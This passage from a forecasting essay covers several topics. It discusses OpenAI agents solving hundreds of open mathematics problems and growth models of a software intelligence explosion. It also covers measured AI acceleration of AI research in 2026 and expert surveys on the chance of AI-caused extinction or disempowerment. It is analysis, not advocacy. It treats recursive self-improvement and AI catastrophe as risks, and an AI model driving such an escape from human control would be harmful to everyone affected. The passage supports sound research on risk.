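Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that the company's agents solved these 372 within weeks, out of 4,000 problems they were given. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the results included 90 from a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and an average solution took about three hours of computing.

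If 1 in 170 open problems is solved each year, 4,000 problems should yield about 24 solutions a year, so the agents did nearly 16 years' work in weeks. At the same rate, the list of 500 should yield about three solutions a year, so 90 solutions would take about 30 years.

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and has not released data on which ones its agents failed to solve, so some may have been easier than AI Impacts' conjectures. That can't explain the whole gap, because the release included some of the hardest problems in their fields. Aaronson (2026) says in *Podcast about the Topic* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on standard approximations is out of practical reach. OpenAI's model proved it. Moshkovitz studied the proof with Subhash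 Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and others, and by late October she was lecturing on it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* covers three further results announced on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logic problem.

The figure of 1 in 170 was an average over years in which people did all the mathematics. It may have been accurate for those years, but it stopped applying when AI agents began attempting conjectures. An attempt is a more natural trial than a year, because the number of attempts in a year depends on how many a company is willing to pay for. OpenAI's agents succeeded on about 9 percent of the problems they tried.

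The problems were also closely linked, so the old rate could be nearly right about each one and still be badly wrong about the chance of solving many in the same year. Someone who treated the 4,000 problems as independent would have considered 372 solutions in one year practically impossible. A better forecast in January would have included a small chance, say 5 percent, that AI would solve 9 percent of them that year. This would have raised the chance for any single problem only from 0.6 to 1 percent, a change few people would have disputed, but it would have raised the chance of hundreds of solutions from practically zero to 5 percent.

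Removing the conjectures from Davidson's four classes would hardly change his 1/300 estimate, since he gave them the least weight. The more troubling possibility is that the same thing could happen to AGI, which is also a research goal that AI systems can work on. The parallel is imperfect because a computer can often check a proof with little computation, while many ideas in AI research need expensive experiments. Even so, a model that counts only human researchers will leave out most of the effort if AI begins to do the research.

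In the researcher-year version, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026, is roughly 5 percent if total research effort keeps growing by 11 percent a year. It rises to roughly 10 percent if AI labour makes the total grow tenfold by then, and to roughly 26 percent if the total grows a thousandfold. The increase is modest because the model gives every doubling of effort about the same small chance of success, which still depends on the first-trial probability of 1/300. Anyone who finds 26 percent too low for a world with a thousand times as much AI research should raise that probability, because redefining the trial again won't fix the problem.

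## Turning uncertainty about growth into a takeoff speed

Forecasters of takeoff speed start from a later stage of AI development than Davidson's prior does. They assume that AI does much of the research and estimate how quickly it will produce better AI.

Forecasters write an equation for how AI improves and give each unknown number in it a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value for each unknown thousands of times and runs the equation forward from every set of draws. If takeoff lasts less than a year in 30 percent of the runs, they forecast a 30 percent chance of a takeoff that short. Some of the distributions come from data, but others are closer to ignorance priors, which are easy to overlook in a large simulation.

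### A growth model for software

A simple version of the equation is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*).

Here *S* is the level of AI software, measured by how much a given set of chips can do with it, so doubling *S* means the same work takes half the computing power. *E* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because doubling a team doesn't double its speed when people duplicate work or wait for each other. The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones.

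While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does it, *E* depends on *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *E* with *S* makes the growth rate proportional to *S*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress then speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, or in other words if

*r* = *λ*/*β*

is greater than 1. Researchers call the result a software intelligence explosion, or a software-only singularity, because it needs no additional chips.

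If the first doubling of *S* takes a time *T*₁, then *n* doublings take

*T*₁ × (1 − 2^(−*n*(*λ*−*β*))) / (1 − 2^(−(*λ*−*β*))).

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *λ* − *β* is 0.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 2.9 years. If it is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 percent longer, and ten take about 10 years. If *λ* and *β* are equal, the formula doesn't apply, but every doubling takes six months, so ten take five years.

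In the accelerating case, the equation also gives infinitely good software after 3.9 years. That is impossible, so a usable model needs a ceiling.

The value of *r* determines only whether progress accelerates. The pace depends on the difference between the exponents *λ* and *β*. When *λ* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.2, ten doublings take 2.9 years. When *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.4, they take 1.9 years, even though *r* is 2 in both cases.

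The history of software research gives some evidence about *r*. If effort and software have both grown at steady rates for a long time, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, a field whose workforce doubles every two years while its software doubles every year has an *r* of 2. In 2024, Ege Erdil and two colleagues estimated *r* in roughly this way for several types of software, and got a value somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition.

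*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that all such work has used flawed data and models. One problem is that computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so crediting all the progress to the researchers overestimates *r*.

### One range for r, three forecasts

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6. Someone who accepts that range but has no view on where *r* falls within it could spread the probability evenly over *r*, its logarithm, or 1/*r*, which is the number of times effort must double to double the software once. This is the same problem as the cube factory, and here the choice determines whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

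The table keeps *λ* at 0.4 and the first doubling at six months.

| Spread evenly over | Chance that *r* exceeds 1 | Median time for ten doublings | Chance of under 3 years | Chance of over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 81% | 2.9 years | 54% | 8% |
| log *r* | 58% | 4.1 years | 30% | 23% |
| 1/*r* | 32% | 8.5 years | 12% | 45% |

Davidson and Houlden used the logarithm, which is the most defensible of the three because it treats *r* and 1/*r* alike. But as with the cubes, the answer depends on where the range ends. Lowering its lower end from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the chance that *r* exceeds 1 from 58 to 44 percent, and it would be hard to show that 0.2 is absurd.

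### What the published models contain

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, set the pattern for later models. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In his model, investment pays for chips and research, better AI automates more of the research, and automated research improves both chips and software. Takeoff speed depended most on how much more effective computing power (chips multiplied by software efficiency) it would take to train AI that could do all the tasks than AI that could do 20 percent. His best guess, based on indirect evidence such as how ability varies with brain size in animals and people, was about ten thousand times as much. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25 percent,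 shorter than three years at about 50 percent and shorter than ten at about 80 percent.

The Forethought report considers only software, not chips, and starts from AI that can fully automate AI research. Each of its three main inputs is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

- The initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves as soon as such AI is in use, runs from 2 to 32 times. Davidson and Houlden got this partly from thought experiments about how much a company would slow down if its researchers were fewer and slower.
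- The range for *r* comes from past efficiency gains, with adjustments for things those gains leave out, including scarce computing power.
- The distance to the limits of software runs from 6 to 16 factors of ten. They estimated part of this by comparing how efficiently AI systems and human brains learn, then guessed how far beyond the brain software could go.

They concluded that an explosion would probably (about 60 percent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but was fairly unlikely (about 20 percent) to compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including growth in chips. Both figures are conditional on AI research being fully automated.

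The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed. It separates writing code from "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, and has AI take over coding first. At its release in December 2025, the model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than that of the model behind the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The group attributed much of the delay to a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before full automation. Its forecasters moved most of the way back to the earlier timeline with their November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

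Each parameter added to a model needs its own prior. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the alternative's median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research and development is late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold. The AI Futures Model's faster forecasts put superintelligence at around the middle of 2031. The simpler model predicts very powerful AI without assuming either full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, which makes the general conclusion a little more robust, though both models depend on trends continuing.

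### Computing power for experiments

The growth equation above includes only thinking in research effort. AI research also uses enormous amounts of computing power to test ideas, and an intelligence explosion in software does not increase the number of chips.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of AI labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the chips fixed, a doubling of software now raises effort by only 41 percent, so *r* has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. On Forethought's range with an even spread over the logarithm, the chance of that is 27 percent. (This exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the range already includes some allowance for scarce computing power.)

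Economists often use a more general formula. With labour *L* and computing power *C* both set to 1 at the start and equally important, effort is

*E* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where a more negative *ρ* means that one is a poorer substitute for the other. If *ρ* is −0.5, ten times as much AI labour raises effort 2.3-fold, a hundred times as much raises it 3.3-fold, and no amount of labour can raise it more than 4-fold. If *ρ* is −0.1, the ceiling is 1,024-fold. Nobody has measured *ρ* well enough to tell these apart. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 with data from four AI companies, and found that labour and computing power were substitutes under one reasonable set of assumptions and complements under another, which took account of how large the experiments at the frontier had become.

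The main reply is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If every doubling of software also doubles the number of experiments that a fixed set of chips can run, both inputs to research grow together and the original condition, *r* greater than 1, applies again. This seems right for experiments of a fixed difficulty. It is less convincing if an idea has to be tested at the scale of the largest current models, because companies have tended to use efficiency gains to make those models better instead of cheaper.

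OpenAI inadvertently ran a small test of how scarce computing power is. In August 2026 it restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that work on other models expanded to use about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. This supports the view that more AI labour would run into a shortage of chips, although we can't tell from it how valuable the waiting experiments were. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

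### Work that AI can't yet do

Some tasks may be hard to automate for a long time, and even a few of them limit the speed of the whole process. If AI instantly does 75 percent of the work on a project, the remaining 25 percent still takes as long as before, so the project runs at most four times as fast. The limit is 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the best public data on which tasks these are. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those that would take four to eight. Success varied a lot with the type of work. Agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of those to launch one and 25 percent of those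 to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

Coming up with ideas may also be part of the work that remains hard to automate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of these researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

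The usual reply is that the share of work left for humans shrinks. It shrank quickly in 2026, when the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI warns that part of that rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over, and the easiest tasks were presumably automated first. Forecasters should therefore put a distribution on the share of work that remains in each future year, instead of treating today's share as fixed or assuming it will reach zero. The last few percent matter most, because automating 99 percent of the work instead of 90 percent raises the maximum speedup tenfold.

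### Diminishing returns

In the simple model, *r* is constant. If software has a ceiling, improvements must become harder as software approaches it, so an *r* that starts above 1 will eventually fall below 1.

Suppose *λ* − *β* starts at 0.2 and drops by 0.05 with each doubling. Progress then speeds up only temporarily instead of exploding. The doublings get shorter until the fifth and sixth, which take a little over four months each, and then get longer again. The tenth takes six months, the same as the first, and all ten together take 4.1 years, compared with 2.9 if *λ* − *β* stayed at 0.2.

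An *r* below 1 also doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. If full automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight and *λ* is 0.4, progress immediately becomes 2.5 times as fast. If *r* is two-thirds, progress then slows, but it returns to its old pace only after software has improved a hundredfold. If a doubling took 15 months before automation, that improvement takes about five years, instead of more than eight at the old pace. People who argue about whether *r* exceeds 1 can therefore miss the size of the initial speed-up, which may matter as much over the first few years.

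### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

Direct measurements of the speed-up began to appear in 2026, and they differ greatly depending on what people measured.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. At OpenAI, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May.

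Measures of progress rose much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and considered the staff polls very weak evidence.

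To turn this into a figure for the model, suppose software and computing power had each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If total progress doubled while computing power's contribution stayed the same, software's contribution must have tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5 on a scale where the old total is 1. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, software would have contributed 0.7 without AI. AI was therefore making software improve about 2.1 times as fast.

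The result surprised people who had thought carefully about this parameter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The result is also evidence against the lower estimate of early speed-ups that the AI Futures Project adopted in December 2025.

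Infobae notes, however, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may have improved more than elsewhere, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI's own figure for output is also far lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. That is only 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's average includes many months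 before its agents became heavily used and the two periods overlap.

A survey of OpenAI's research staff suggests something in between. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its computing power, agents must raise output by 43 percent to make up for a 30 percent loss. If output grows only with the square root of computing power, the figure is 20 percent. The same calculation for headcount gives 67 and 29 percent. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they come from heavy users and imply a speed-up of about 1.2 to 1.7 times, far below 12.

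A forecaster could reasonably use a range of 1.2 to 3 for the speed-up in late 2026, which is much narrower than anyone could have justified a year earlier. But the range is little help in estimating *r*. Handing research to AI raises the pace once, whatever the value of *r*. *r* determines what happens afterwards if computing power stays fixed, and in 2026 computing power was growing fast. For the same reason, the dispute about experiments isn't settled by METR finding no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR was also not confident in that finding, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

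A company could get more useful evidence by giving some teams unlimited agents and a fixed allocation of chips, giving others more chips, and comparing how fast the two groups' algorithms improve over several months.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two forecasters who had seen this evidence still disagreed. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. He thought full automation of AI research in 2027 was slightly more likely than not, unless companies slowed down substantially. He expected progress to accelerate a lot afterwards, and weaknesses of current AI, such as needing far more data than people do, to then disappear fairly quickly.

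Erdil said the main difference was how strongly each of them believed in the feedback loop when computing power and data are fixed. A true explosion requires the loop to continue through many factors of ten before it stops, which means *r* in the growth model has to start above 1 and stay there for a long time. He considered the evidence too weak for high confidence that the loop would last that long.

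The gap is smaller than it sounds. Someone at 15 percent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6 to 1 to reach 50 percent, and Patel reports that both men agreed the difference was not huge.

It is harder to tell which parameter Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about. An explosion before 2029 requires AI research to be automated in time and the feedback loop to then run far enough. Probabilities of 75 percent for the first and 70 percent for the second give 53 percent, close to Kokotajlo's view. Erdil's 15 percent could come from 75 percent for automation and 20 percent for the loop, which fits his explanation. But his median date for full automation is 2040, and a constant hazard with that median gives only a 14 percent chance of automation within three years. On those numbers, most of his doubt would be about automation. Evidence on *r* should move him most if he mainly doubts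 the loop, but if he mainly doubts automation, he should pay more attention to whether agents improve at tasks they still fail, such as the three-quarters of serving-code tasks they could not finish in October.

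## Eliciting and pooling expert judgement

Erdil and Kokotajlo had to defend their numbers in a debate, but most experts who publish a probability never do. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes the post and jokes that anyone confused by the question can just make up a number.

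Expert elicitation is a set of methods for getting probabilities from experts in a way that others can examine. The organisers choose the experts and word the question. They ask each expert for a probability, or for a distribution when the answer is a quantity or a date. They then show the experts one another's answers and reasons and let them revise. If the truth becomes known, they score the answers. Finally, they pool the answers into one. Each step can change the result, and the wording and the pooling rule can each change it several-fold.

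### What structured protocols add

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed a protocol that weights experts by how well they judge their own uncertainty. Before the real question, each expert answers ten or twenty calibration questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time and above the high value 5 percent of the time. The expert's calibration score is the probability that someone whose ranges were accurate would do at least as badly by chance.

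Suppose 4 of 20 true values fall outside one expert's ranges and 8 fall outside another's, with half of each expert's misses above the range and half below. The first expert scores 0.62 and the second 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about a hundred times the weight of the second.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion instead of scores. Experts write down their judgements privately, a facilitator fits a curve to each and shows the curves to the group, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on one distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion could reasonably hold. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also starts with private estimates and a discussion, but each expert then makes a second private estimate and the organisers average them. This protects the result from a dominant personality,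 but it means averaging views that the discussion never reconciled.

These protocols suit some AI risks better than others. Malcolm Murray and colleagues ran a pilot study in 2025 in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI models, to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. The researchers found the approach promising but in need of improvement. Organisers of such a study could write decent calibration questions from past attacks and test results, but it is hard to say what a relevant calibration question would be for human extinction.

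### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The best-known survey of AI researchers relies on a large number of respondents and does not take their track records into account. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers that AI Impacts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. About 15 percent of those invited took part.

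Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the pooled forecasts put a 50 percent chance on the task milestone by 2047 and on the occupation milestone only by 2116.

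Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, which also exceeded 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after one in which people had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may well have made full automation seem further away.

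The form in which respondents answered also affected their forecasts. Half gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two forms, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

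Grace and colleagues pooled the answers by fitting a curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. A small group can therefore account for most of the pooled probability for an early date. The pooled chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 was 10 percent, as it would be if a fifth of respondents gave it a 50 percent chance and the rest gave it zero.

Opinion also moved quickly. The even-chance date for tasks was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, so the 2047 figure predates most of the progress that a current forecaster would want to consider. On risk, Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme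 disempowerment was 10 percent, with a quarter of them saying 1 percent or less and a quarter saying 25 percent or more.

People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates, but the people who responded could still differ in their opinions from those who didn't. In *FAQ*, a later defence of the method, Grace points out that another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4 percent.

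### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, used a more demanding method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, the 169 participants were 89 experts on AI and other threats and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could earn money by persuading others.

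The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

After months of argument changed few minds, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Much of the disagreement came from general views about how the world works rather than from particular facts about AI.

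The choice of experts probably explains part of the gap. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. It's hard to correct for this because concern about AI risk may lead people to study it, or studying it may make them concerned.

Wording can have a far larger effect on tiny probabilities than on dates. In related research, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) points out this 750,000-fold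 difference. People tend to give whole numbers on a percentage scale and very small ones after seeing a list of rare accidents, so neither median is a good measure of what the public believes. Experts may be less affected, but anyone who quotes a probability below 1 percent should know which scale the respondents used.

### What happened to the tournament's short-range forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

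| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models explains them all. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The actual ratio is probably closer to that of any single result, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

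The experts' advantage also disappeared on other topics. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting rapid change seems to have helped the experts on AI and hurt them on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

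The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Weighting the participants by their scores, much as Cooke's method does, would therefore have done little to settle whether the extinction risk is nearer 0.38 or 3 percent. The experts gave a 9 percent chance, and the superforecasters a 1 percent chance, that Nick Bostrom will agree by 2030 that AGI exists, so that year will provide a further test.

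### Why a track record hardly tests tiny probabilities

Even a very long record may not show which of two forecasters is better. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a perfect forecaster who always reports an event's true probability and a cautious one who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They ask how many forecasts it would take to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the perfect forecaster is better if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

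The log score and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

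Call the cautious forecaster's floor *ε*, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events less likely than *ε*, which are a share *ε* of the total. On those events the perfect forecaster's expected advantage is of the order of *ε* under the log score and *ε*² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to about *ε*² and *ε*³. Luck, meanwhile, makes the average score over *N* events vary by about √(0.1/*N*). For the advantage to stand out from the luck, *N* must be of the order of

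1/*ε*⁴ = 100 million under the log score, and 1/*ε*⁶ = 1 trillion under the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tiny risks. Their two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects each one separately. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events less likely than 1 percent, and a test could use just those. Extreme exaggeration is even easier to detect. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events, when the real chance of each is one in a million, expects three to happen and will almost certainly see none.

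The more serious obstacle is finding a few hundred settled questions that resemble extinction by AI. Someone could exaggerate the danger from asteroids but judge the danger from AI correctly, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, which doesn't depend on their arithmetic.

They also argue that scoring rules push reported risks upwards. The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 percent and turns out to be wrong. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 10 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 3.4 percent, although the middle guess is 0.1 percent. This is hardly a flaw in the rule, since someone with those beliefs should also accept bets at odds based on 3.4 percent. The 10 percent possibility contributes nearly all of the danger.

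### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, and few people will wait until 2100 for a reward. Reciprocal scoring avoids the delay by rewarding forecasters for how well they predict the forecasts of others. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as good as those from ordinary scoring.

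The tournament used the method for its long-range questions. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for extinction by AI. If there is little evidence to find, more effort won't help much. And now that the tournament's medians are public, a forecaster in a later round can predict the others by starting from 0.38 percent or 3 percent and adjusting slightly. The range of answers would then narrow even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

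### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started asking a panel the same questions repeatedly to track how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the general public.

A forecast of people's opinions can easily be mistaken for the probability of an event, as happened with an early result from the panel. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 percent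 chance that everyone will choose it, and only the second expects a real chance of clearly rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and others pointed out the error.

The panel's AGI dates also need careful reading because they are conditional. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter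 after 2065. These answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50 percent nearer 2057. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median date of 2047.

When the survey began, the best AI model could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel also answered months before that autumn's mathematical results, so a panelist might well give an earlier date now.

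The next round, in May and June, covered catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The table combines the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with overall figures from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
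| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The conditional rows are more useful because readers can weight them by their own view of how fast AI will progress. Someone who considers rapid progress 75 percent likely and slow progress 25 percent likely would get 8 percent by 2100 instead of 5 percent.

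The last row comes from a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. By July 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That benchmark contains ordinary questions that soon resolve, so accuracy on it may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe, whether by models or by superforecasters. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

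The panel also forecast smaller harms, and this forecast can be tested much sooner. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 and, if it does, an even chance that the event will come by 2035. Together, these imply about a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035.

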